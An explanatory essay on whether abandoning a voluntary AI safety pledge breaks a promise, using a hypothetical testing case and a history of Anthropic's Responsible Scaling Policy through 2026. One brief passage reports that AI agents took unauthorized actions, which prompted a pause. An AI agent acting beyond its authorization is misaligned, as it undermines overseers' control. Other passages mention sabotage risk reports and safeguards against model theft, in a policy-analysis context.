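# Whether breaking a voluntary AI safety commitment is a wrong or only calls for justification

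## The question and the distinctions it rests on

A voluntary AI safety pledge is a public statement by a company that it will take a safety measure the law does not require. Developers of the most capable AI models have made many such pledges since 2023 and have weakened or dropped some of them. In 2026, for example, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause when its safeguards fell short. One view is that a company that does this has broken its word. Another is that the pledge was voluntary, so the company may change course and owes the public at most a good explanation.

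What a company calls a "pledge" may be a promise or only a statement of intent. A promise gives someone a right to have it kept and the power to release the promisor from it. A statement of intent only reports what the speaker now plans to do, and the speaker can change those plans without breaking a promise.

### Three kinds of pledge

Extended evaluation is the simplest kind. A company tests a model for longer, or more widely, than any law requires, often with people from outside. The commitments that the White House secured from leading AI companies in 2023 began with a pledge of this sort. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies committed to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests were to cover risks ranging from biological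 weapons to cyberattacks.

In a staged release, a company first opens a model to a small group, such as vetted researchers. It then widens access as it learns how people use and misuse the model.

A conditional pause is what a 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, calls an "if-then commitment": if a model has capability X, the company will delay release or further development until safeguards Y are in place. The primer's example is a model that could walk a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The company could not deploy or even store that model until determined users reliably failed to get such advice from it and terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it. OpenAI's framework at the time sorted risks into four levels and scored models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower, and develop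 it further only if it scored "high" or lower.

A company that pledges a conditional pause gives up little unless the capability that triggers it appears. The Carnegie Endowment considers this an advantage, because people who think dangerous capabilities are far off can accept the pledge and expect to do little beyond running tests. But the company may not feel the full burden until years later, in a market very different from the one in which it made the pledge.

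Companies took on these measures when there were few binding rules for advanced AI. Wang and colleagues name the EU's AI Act and a US executive order as mandatory measures, but much of global policy depended on what companies agreed to do. The companies that made the White House commitments said they intended to follow them until regulation on the same issues came into force. A later administration rescinded the executive order, but nobody formally revoked the pledges.

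Voluntary measures let companies try different methods, and one set of commitments could span countries with different legal systems. The Carnegie Endowment also hoped that pledges would serve as prototypes for later regulation. However, Wang and colleagues note that voluntary measures carry no penalties for noncompliance and often include no way to check compliance. A company that drops a pledge may lose some of its reputation, but the pledge itself exposes it to no fine, so what the company owes is mainly a moral question.

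The wording of the pledges does not settle that question. Sixteen companies accepted a common set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies "undertake" to develop their models responsibly, and in the extreme case they "commit not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they cannot keep below set thresholds. This is the language of promising, but the same text describes the commitments as voluntary and allows that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", in which case they will publish their reasons. A reader could therefore take the text as a promise or as a policy that includes a duty to explain changes.

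### The eight-week case

Real pledges come with long documents and disputed histories, so I use a simpler case here. Suppose a company announces that outside testers will have eight weeks with each new model before release. No law requires outside testing. The company then releases its next model after testers have had it for three weeks.

The description leaves out why the company cut the testing short, what exactly it promised in the announcement and what discretion it reserved, whether anyone planned around the eight weeks, and how dangerous the model was. Judgments about the case change with these details.

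### Obligation, justification and excuse

An obligation is an act that others may demand of someone and may blame that person for omitting, unless there is a justification or an excuse. Someone who borrows a neighbour's ladder for the weekend has an obligation to return it, so the neighbour may ask for it and may fairly be annoyed if it isn't back by Wednesday. The philosopher Darwall, in *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down*, treats the link with blame as part of the concept of obligation. Darwall also separates obligations to a particular person from obligations for which people answer to the moral community at large. The borrower has an obligation to the neighbour, who can cancel it by saying "keep it". No one can release a person from the obligation not to torment a stray dog. If the company in the eight-week case had an obligation, it matters whether it owed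 the testing to identifiable people who could have released it, or whether anyone may hold it to account.

Most obligations are pro tanto, meaning that they have real weight but a stronger obligation can outweigh them. In the standard example, from Ross's *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930), a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but by missing the appointment he could help the victims of an accident. Ross thinks he should help. But Ross denies that promises are just one more means to good results. If keeping the promise and helping a stranger would do equal good, Ross would keep the promise without hesitation. In his view, the good at stake outweighs the promise only when that good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial, and even then the promise keeps its weight. Ross's own term was "prima facie duty", for which he apologised because it suggests a mere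 appearance that a closer look might dispel.

A wrong is an unjustified breach of an obligation. A man who leaves his friend waiting in order to help at an accident has breached his obligation to meet the friend, but he has done no wrong. If he had stayed at home because he could not be bothered to go, he would have wronged his friend.

Justifying a breach means showing that the reasons for it were good enough, in the circumstances, to make it permissible. But "justified" has a second use that causes confusion here. The legal philosopher Edwards (2025), in *Justification as Excuse Plus*, distinguishes a broad sense, in which any permissible act is justified, from a narrow one, in which the reasons for an act must not be outweighed by the reasons against it. Edwards imagines going out for a late drink with a friend when the reasons for an early night are stronger. The drink is unjustified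 in the narrow sense, but nobody would call it impermissible. Likewise, a critic might show that releasing after three weeks was a poor decision, because the reasons to wait were stronger, without showing that it was a wrong. To show that, the critic must also show that there was an obligation to wait.

An excuse lessens blame without showing that the act was right. In *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, Duff gives the example of a person who knocks over and breaks someone's vase but had no way of knowing it was there. There was every reason not to break the vase, but it would be unfair to blame the person. In everyday speech, people don't always distinguish excuses from justifications. A student who was ill in bed is said to have an "excuse" for missing class, but Duff points out that the student is usually offering a justification, since students may stay away when ill. Someone who arrives late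 to a meeting and says "I couldn't get away" usually means that they had good reason to stay where they were, not that they were unable to leave.

When a company says it "had to" release after three weeks, it may mean that releasing early was right, or that it was a mistake for which nobody could fairly blame the company under that pressure. These two defences need different evidence.

A duty to justify is a duty to give the people affected by a departure adequate reasons for it. This duty can exist even where the departure was permitted. Suppose a woman has driven a colleague to work for years as a favour, and one day stops. She never promised to continue and is free to stop, but the colleague can reasonably expect to hear why. Duff supplies part of this idea by separating responsibility from liability: someone who breaks a vase has to answer for it, even if the answer shows they are not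 to blame. But there was conclusive reason not to break the vase, whereas the driver had no obligation to keep driving. The claim that people can owe reasons for something they were free to do therefore goes beyond Duff's example, and not everyone will accept it.

A person can also owe an explanation because they had an obligation that a stronger one outweighed. Moral residue is what a person still owes after a justified breach, such as regret, explanation or repair. Philosophy Now's *When Worlds moral and causal Collide* gives the example of a missed dinner date. A more stringent duty kept one friend away while the other sat worrying. The absent friend did the right thing but still owes at least an explanation and an apology. The driver owes her colleague only reasons, but the absent friend also owes an apology because he or she broke an obligation.

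### Beyond the law and beyond duty

An act is supererogatory if it is morally better than some permitted alternative but not required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002) traces modern discussion of the idea to a 1958 article by J. O. Urmson on saints and heroes, whose best-known example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save others. Wider definitions also include small favours, such as carrying a stranger's suitcase up the stairs.

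Some philosophers deny that any act is supererogatory, because they hold that we ought always to do whatever is best. Even if such acts exist, an impersonal body such as a government may be incapable of them if they require an altruistic motive. One could say the same of a company that makes safety pledges partly to win customers. Defining supererogation by the act alone, regardless of motive, avoids this difficulty.

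Talk of "voluntary" safety measures tends to conflate whether a measure goes beyond what the law requires with whether it goes beyond what morality requires. Telling a friend's secret to a roomful of strangers is usually legal but shabby, while giving a kidney to a stranger goes beyond both legal and moral duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two boundaries, saying that morality leaves supererogatory acts to free choice much as the law leaves many moral duties unenforced, a parallel that makes sense only if the boundaries lie in different places.

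A safety pledge by definition goes beyond what the law requires, but that doesn't show whether it also goes beyond what is morally required. In the eight-week case, the answer depends on the model. If the model might help a novice make a weapon, eight weeks of outside testing could be the moral minimum. If it is a slightly faster version of a model that people have used safely for a year, three weeks may be enough, and eight more than is morally required.

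A pledge may also change what morality requires. Driving someone to the airport in the middle of the night is a favour nobody can demand, unless the driver has promised to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes promissory obligations as voluntary in that people need not make promises, but they must keep the ones they make, and they owe this only to the people they promised. So even if eight weeks of testing was more than morality required before the announcement, it may have become obligatory afterwards. That depends on whether the announcement was a promise, which is one of the main points in dispute.

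### Four verdicts and five views

Four verdicts on the company are open.

| Verdict | Did it have an obligation to wait eight weeks? | What it owes after releasing at three |
|---|---|---|
| No complaint | No | Nothing, not even reasons |
| An explanation is owed | No | Adequate reasons, given to those affected |
| A justified breach that leaves something owed | Yes, but something stronger outweighed it | An explanation, with regret or repair |
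| A wrong | Yes, and nothing outweighed it | An admission of fault and repair; others may blame it, though an excuse may lessen the blame |

A company explaining a permitted change can look the same from outside as one explaining a justified breach, because both publish their reasons. If the company was free to release early, sensible reasons are enough, but if it had an obligation to wait, its reasons must outweigh that obligation. They might if, for example, the model could close a security hole in hospital software that attackers were already using. Even then, the company would have to make up for the five weeks of missing tests, perhaps by letting the outside testers finish and publishing what they find.

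A company that owes only an explanation can still do wrong by keeping silent or giving false reasons. The wrong would then be the silence or the deceit, and the early release would still be permitted.

Five views of what a company owes when it makes a pledge lead to different verdicts, or to the same verdict for different reasons. Some of these views are compatible. For instance, someone could hold both that the company broke a promise and that it should have done the testing even if it had never promised to.

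- A dropped pledge is a broken promise: in announcing the eight weeks the company gave its word, and it had to keep it unless a stronger obligation intervened.
- The pledge was a policy open to revision: the company reported how it then planned to work, and it may change its plans.
- A pledge beyond duty calls only for justification: eight weeks was more than morality required, so the company owes good reasons for stopping short and nothing else, a position that can draw on the account of supererogation given by Ferry (2015), in *Beyond Obligation*.
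- The wrong lies in misleading those who relied: the company is at fault if it led people to count on eight weeks of testing and then let them down.
- The company owed the safety measures without any pledge: whoever releases a potentially dangerous model must test it properly, whatever they have or have not announced.

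## Anthropic's pause pledge, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. It was the first framework from an AI company to tie safeguards to how dangerous the company's models might become. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new policies for the research organisation GovAI. The original RSP included a pledge to pause, which remained in the policy in some form until Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026.

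### The 2023 wording

Anthropic modelled the policy on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Each AI Safety Level (ASL) paired a degree of danger with the safeguards it required. Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, meaning it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but was not yet much help to an attacker. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of a catastrophe through misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. Anthropic gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

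Anthropic (2023) also pledged to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to put the matching safeguards in place.

Under the policy, Anthropic would test a model each time the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. If the tests showed warning signs of the next level, and the security needed to store such a model was missing, staff would stop training and study the risk. If they concluded that the test had been too cautious, they would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming. If the danger was real, training would stay stopped until the safeguards existed. If the model had already passed the next level, staff would lock down its weights (the files that make up the model) and executives would consider deleting them. Anthropic promised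 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It expected its main ASL-3 measures to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might matter within a year or two.

People now disagree about how firm the pledge was. Williams and Freund quote Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, describing the old commitments to pause as "implied". The 2023 text partly supports him, since Anthropic wrote that following the safety levels "implies" a commitment to pause. But two pages later, in a list of its initial commitments, Anthropic made the commitment explicit, at least for training: "We commit to pause training before a model's capability level outstrips" the containment measures in place.

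### Amendments and emergencies

A revision clause let Anthropic's board change the RSP after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who oversee the company's public-benefit mission. The company had to record each change in the published document before acting on it. It expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a level or adjusting the tests, but the clause did not limit the size or direction of amendments.

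The escape clause, which let Anthropic depart from the pledge under stated conditions, was much narrower. Anthropic could envisage substantially loosening its restrictions in "a situation of extreme emergency". Its example was a case where a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped, and where AI would help with the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would present its case to the public as far as it could.

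A commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have fitted that description. In a footnote on how to measure the danger that a model adds, Anthropic had also said it would not count other companies' language models as part of the background risk, because that could start a "race to the bottom". Anthropic wrote that although another company's model might pose a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

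### The wider exception of October 2024

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) took effect on 15 October 2024. It opened by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, opened with the same sentence.

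A footnote to version 2.0 contained a broader escape clause. Williams and Freund report that it covered the case in which another actor "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards. If it did so, it promised to invest significantly in making the case to the US government for regulation that would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

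The 2023 exception required a bad actor and an imminent global catastrophe, while the 2024 exception required only a competitor with weaker safeguards and a sufficiently capable model, a situation ordinary competition could easily produce. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, but add that many people still believed the pledge was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Whether the company misled anyone depends partly on what its staff told outsiders.

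Anthropic relaxed its testing rules in the same revision. It lengthened the regular interval between full evaluations from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin that it had found it could not measure with confidence. It also admitted to a few small departures from the 2023 text, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility.

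### The dispute of May 2025

In 2023 Anthropic thought it was too early to define ASL-4, so it committed to defining the capabilities and warning signs for that level before it first trained an ASL-3 model. The pause pledge depended on this commitment, because Anthropic could not pause at a threshold it had not defined.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under ASL-3 safeguards. Critics objected that it had broken its promise to define ASL-4 by then, but Anthropic had withdrawn that promise on 31 March, in version 2.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In the changelog to version 3.0 (2026), the company explains that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so defining a whole level ahead would add needless complexity. It committed instead to reconsider its full list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards.

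Anthropic had done part of the work in version 2.1, which added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons and split the threshold for automated AI research in two. But according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 safeguards themselves. It also withdrew the promise less than eight weeks before it released the model. Because the promise concerned training, it may already have been due by 31 March, depending on when the model's training passed the ASL-3 mark. That date cannot be determined from the publication dates.

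Anthropic gave the withdrawal little prominence. On its policy web page, it summarised version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds, but not the commitment it replaced. Someone who read only that page would not have learned that Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier commitment.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic made another change in version 2.2, which excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Previously, the company had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not significantly affect the risk.

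### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, the day it took effect, so outsiders had no advance notice and could not object beforehand. The company called the new version a comprehensive rewrite.

Anthropic had dropped its general pledge to pause. Williams and Freund say it is now unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet the commitments it still makes. Anthropic also stopped setting out safeguards for levels well beyond its current models, because it had found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

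The old policy also required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" for any model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, explaining how it had reduced the model's risks to an acceptable level. Version 3.0 dropped this requirement. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had determined that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but conceded that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Anthropic therefore removed the requirement when it was close to applying, though this doesn't prove that the approaching threshold prompted the rewrite.

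Williams and Freund also noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, along with references to cyber operations. It gave no reason for the removals in the new text.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" when safeguards lag (2023) | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors |
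| Acceptable risk | No training or deployment unless safeguards keep risks "below acceptable levels" (2024) | Recommendations for the industry, which "we cannot commit to following" alone |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones (2024) | No escape clause, since the stricter safeguards are no longer unilateral commitments |
| The next level | Define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model (2023, withdrawn in 2025) | A "strong argument" for safety in place of fixed levels |
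| Future plans | Safeguards required at each level | Roadmap goals that are "not hard commitments" |

### What remained and what was new

Anthropic moved its most demanding standards into a column of "industry-wide recommendations". Under these, for example, a developer whose AI could dramatically speed up research should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, even a group backed by a leading state, significantly more able to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security at about Level 4 on a scale from the research institute RAND, a level meant to stop theft by states. The developer should also be able to stop insiders, including its chief executive, from misusing the model. Anthropic said it would plan around these recommendations and lobby for them, but it did not commit to meeting them alone.

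Other commitments hold whatever competitors do. Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological misuse, including classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, access controls and rewards for people who find flaws. If its models gain serious opportunities for sabotage, it will publish what it knows about their abilities and behaviour, and how it monitors them. If its models can automate AI research, it will pursue ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and test the models systematically for dangerous tendencies. Williams and Freund consider these commitments relatively modest but stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

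An appendix contains what is left of the pledge to delay. It applies to "highly capable" models, which in version 3.0 meant models that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it believes it has lost its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety measures are at least as good. If a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

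Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if rivals were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic cannot tell what its rivals are doing, which the company expects to happen often. In that case, the old policy kept the stronger safeguards in force, while version 3.0 lets Anthropic proceed without them.

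To make up for this, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report on its public models and on any internal models that pose significant additional risks, assessing the overall risk and explaining whether the benefits justify it. It will also admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it decides to go ahead largely because its model adds little to the danger from other companies' systems, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

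Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions.

The other addition was a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic may change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it cannot reach them. Williams and Freund compare this to a student marking their own homework, because the company sets the goals and grades its own progress.

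Their verdict was mixed. They thought dropping the pledge made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they feared that other companies would follow its example without being as open. But they had also doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, and on balance they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a commitment it would not keep.

### Anthropic's reasons

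Anthropic presented the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the risk to society depends on all developers together, whereas its old policy had committed it to making its own models acceptably safe whatever others did. It said that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In its view, the developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit, and the world could end up less safe.

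Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. It therefore used its power to amend the policy to remove the pledge, and did not claim in the new policy that a rival had triggered the 2024 escape clause. Anthropic publicly withdrew its pledge first, unlike the company in the eight-week case, which leaves its announcement standing and then releases early.

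Williams and Freund report a further reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced the company to pause or adopt very expensive safeguards.

### Changes since February 2026

Anthropic has amended the policy four times since the rewrite. In version 3.1, on 2 April, it responded to readers who had found parts of the text unclear, and stated that it could still pause whenever it thought fit. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains the added line that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even outside the scenarios in the appendix. The line states an intention but does not restore the old pledge. Anthropic said that the amendment did not significantly change the policy's substance.

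Version 3.2, later in April, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In May, version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

With version 3.4, on 8 July, Anthropic cut back a promise it had made in February. It had said it would share complete Risk Reports with all staff who held regular clearance, and had pointed to this large internal readership as a check on what it removed from the public versions. It now promises complete copies to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to the rest. Anthropic said some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. In the same version, it promised to disclose every redaction in the public report.

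Version 3.4 also changed the threshold for automated research. It now requires either that AI progress run at about double its earlier pace or that models be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met if AI tools were speeding up the work but overall progress was steady or slowing.

By November the threshold was no longer distant. The evaluation group METR, which had advised Anthropic on the 2023 policy under an earlier name, examined the company's August Risk Report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

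Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company based this decision on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. The company did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to delay only if one of the two competitor scenarios in the appendix applies.

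Anthropic has nevertheless paused some of its work. In September it halted some training and evaluations after finding that AI agents had taken unauthorized actions, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. The delay was to last six weeks, but Amodei said it could go on longer if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

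In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argues for a slower pace and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The company's Roadmap of 19 October includes a plan for a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). When Anthropic last updated its policy page, on 2 December 2026, version 3.4 was still in force.

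## The view that a dropped pledge is a broken promise

On this view, the company in the eight-week case broke its word, and that complaint is separate from any worry about the model. Suppose a rival that never made a pledge releases an equally risky model after three weeks of testing. Defenders of the promise view think the first company has more to answer for than the rival, because it went back on what it told people.

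A promise also restricts how the company may reason afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that a promise gives the person who makes it a reason to keep it and a further reason to disregard most of the considerations against keeping it. Someone who has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday can't reopen the matter that morning because it is raining. If the announcement was a promise, the company could not simply ask after three weeks whether another five were worth the delay. It could have foreseen lost sales and impatient customers when it made the pledge, and it had undertaken to accept them.

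### Promising as a social practice

Hume found it mysterious that people could create obligations merely by speaking, and compared it to transubstantiation, the doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. Liberman (2020) groups the explanations that still have support by whether they appeal to a social practice, to the expectations that a promise raises, or to people's power to bind themselves.

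Hume explained promising as a human invention. People notice that they all do better when they can count on each other's word, so they keep theirs, and eventually they disapprove morally of anyone who doesn't. John Rawls developed the idea by comparing promising with baseball, where nobody could hit a home run without rules that define one. The central rule of promising is that a person who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances must do X, unless certain excusing conditions hold. Rawls added a principle of fairness, that anyone who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a just institution must do their part in it. On this view, a promise-breaker takes advantage of the trust that other people maintain by keeping their promises.

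A company gains a lot when people believe its safety pledges. Regulators may hold off, and researchers who care about safety may join it. If it keeps those gains but drops the testing it pledged, it free-rides on everyone who keeps their word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related complaint in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that Anthropic broke promises in ways that made future trust and coordination harder, between labs and governments as well as with Anthropic itself.

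Scanlon objected that practice theories misidentify the victim. If the wrong lies in exploiting a shared practice, everyone who upholds the practice has the same ground for complaint. But van Roojen explains in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that while outsiders may blame the promise-breaker, the apology should go to the promisee, whose forgiveness is the one that matters. This objection is weaker for public pledges than for private promises, because when a company cuts safety testing short, everybody may well share the complaint.

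The practice theory has more trouble with the wording of pledges. Companies write that they are "committed to" customer service and the environment, and few readers think these statements are promises. Someone who relies on Rawls has to show that a safety policy differs from such statements and counts as a promise under the practice.

### Assurance and Principle F

Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, contrasts the practice view with the view that a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. His own theory explains this direct wrong through Principle F, which has six conditions. To apply them, suppose a university biosecurity group published an open letter asking AI companies to give outside testers more time, and the company announced its eight weeks in reply.

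1. The company voluntarily and intentionally leads the group to expect eight weeks of testing, unless the group agrees to less. The company chose to publish the figure, so this holds as long as the group believed it.
2. The company knows that the group wants assurance on this point. The open letter makes that plain.
3. The company acts in order to give the assurance, and has good reason to think it has succeeded. A direct reply to the letter is good evidence of this. If the company had published the figure only to attract customers, the condition would fail.
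4. The group knows that the company has these aims and beliefs. It can gather this from the reply.
5. The company intends the group to know this, and knows that it does. A leaked memo would not be enough, even if the group read it and believed every word.
6. The group knows that the company has this knowledge and intention. Both sides therefore understand what has passed between them, and neither can later say that the other merely overheard a plan.

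When all six conditions hold, the company must provide the eight weeks unless the group consents to less or some special justification exists. This is so even if the company never used the word "promise", since van Roojen points out that Principle F can apply even when nobody has made a promise.

A worried parent who read about the pledge in a newspaper may also meet the conditions of Principle F, if the company needs to know only that such readers exist, not who they are. Someone who never heard of the pledge does not meet them, because the company did not lead that person to expect anything. Principle F therefore supports an obligation to members of the public who knew about the pledge, but it leaves out many of the people a dangerous model could harm.

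Assurance is also different from protection against loss. Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023), a set of teaching notes, retells Scanlon's example of a man who asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him. He would have acted the same way if you had refused, but you still break your promise if you tell the story. Scanlon's weaker principles on care and loss would let you tell it if you warned him in time, but Principle F requires you to keep quiet. In the same way, the company could not escape its eight-week commitment by announcing in week two that it would stop at three.

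Principle F does less well with people who never believed the pledge. Zvi quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had "the faintest, tiniest credence" in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic gave him no assurance, so by the first condition it owed him nothing. Scanlon discusses a similar case, the profligate pal, who has broken so many promises that his friend no longer believes him. If an obligation requires an expectation, the pal owes less than a reliable friend would, and a company could reduce its obligations by becoming notorious for ignoring them, which seems backwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of such theories must either accept this result or find another basis for the obligation.

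The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace also object that Principle F is circular. The promisee expects performance because the promisor has an obligation, but under Principle F the promisor has an obligation only if the promisee already expects performance. They conclude that the expectation must come from somewhere else, and suggest the social practice of promising. Van Roojen replies that Principle F does not require any of its six conditions to hold before the others, so all six can come to hold together. He thinks the real issue is whether the promisee can have the right kind of reason to believe the promisor, and he argues that this is possible. The circularity matters less for corporate pledges, because outsiders often have independent evidence of what a company will do. If the company has signed contracts with testers for eight weeks, people have good reason to expect eight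 weeks of testing, whatever they think about its sense of duty.

### A power to give others a claim

Some philosophers think the duty to keep a promise doesn't depend on expectations. In their view, people have the power to give others a claim over what they do, much as an owner can give property away. H. L. A. Hart wrote that the promisee gains temporary authority over the promisor in the matter at hand. The theories differ on why people have this power. Raz bases it on the value of being able to shape one's life and cooperate with others, and he allows that institutions can have it too, though for somewhat different reasons. Seana Shiffrin thinks people need it to conduct close relationships on terms of equal respect.

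David Owens argues that people often want authority over what others do for its own sake. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require you to drive me, and I may value that right as well as the assurance that you will turn up. His account fits safety pledges surprisingly well. No law gave the public any say over when the company in the eight-week case released its model, but a pledge that worked as Owens describes would give them one, at least for those eight weeks. Shiffrin's explanation fits less easily, since few people have a close relationship with an AI company.

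On this account Yudkowsky's disbelief makes no difference, because a person can hold a claim without expecting anyone to honour it. However, Raz defines these powers as exercised through acts that people intend to have that effect. The company therefore gave others a claim only if it meant to, or at least presented itself as meaning to. Anthropic's 2023 sentence "We commit to pause training" is evidence that it did, though the clause that let its board revise the policy is evidence against this.

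### Promising what nobody could demand

An aunt who promises to pay for her nephew's driving lessons has to pay, even though she never had to offer. This holds on each of the three accounts. Rawls's rule covers whatever the speaker promised to do, Principle F applies whether or not the act was already a duty, and a power to bind oneself would be of little use if it covered only what one already had to do.

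No one could have demanded eight weeks of testing before the company pledged it, but that does not show that the company was free to stop after three weeks.

Under the common law doctrine of consideration, courts generally will not enforce a promise unless the promisor received something in exchange, so the nephew would probably lose in court. Most people would still think the aunt had let him down. Because she did not owe him the lessons before she promised them, it may take less to outweigh the promise. If she loses her job, she can reasonably tell him that the lessons will have to wait, whereas she could not so easily stop repaying a loan. But she would still be acknowledging her promise and asking him to accept a reason for not keeping it.

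### Who could accept the promise, or release the company

The aunt and her nephew both know that he is the promisee, but it is much less clear who the promisee is when a company makes a pledge to the public. Darwall compares a promise to a gift, which nobody can force on an unwilling recipient. A promise exists only if the promisee accepts it, or at least does not reject it. Readers of a company's website have no obvious way to do either. If not objecting is enough, then millions of people who never heard of the pledge have accepted it, which is far from what acceptance usually means.

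Hallie Liberto has a more promising answer. She argues that a promise can bind before anyone accepts it, and that it can be accepted later, even by people nobody had identified when it was made. A shop that promises a refund to any dissatisfied customer has bound itself to people who have not yet shopped there. Likewise, a researcher who learns of a safety pledge a year after it was made and calls on the company to honour it could become a promisee at that point.

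A promisee is easier to identify when a government is involved. Companies made the 2023 commitments to the White House, which could accept them on behalf of the American public and could later have released the companies from them. Anthropic published its RSP on its own initiative, so it is less clear who the promisee would be. The candidates include governments, Anthropic's staff, researchers who had pressed for such policies and everyone its models put at risk.

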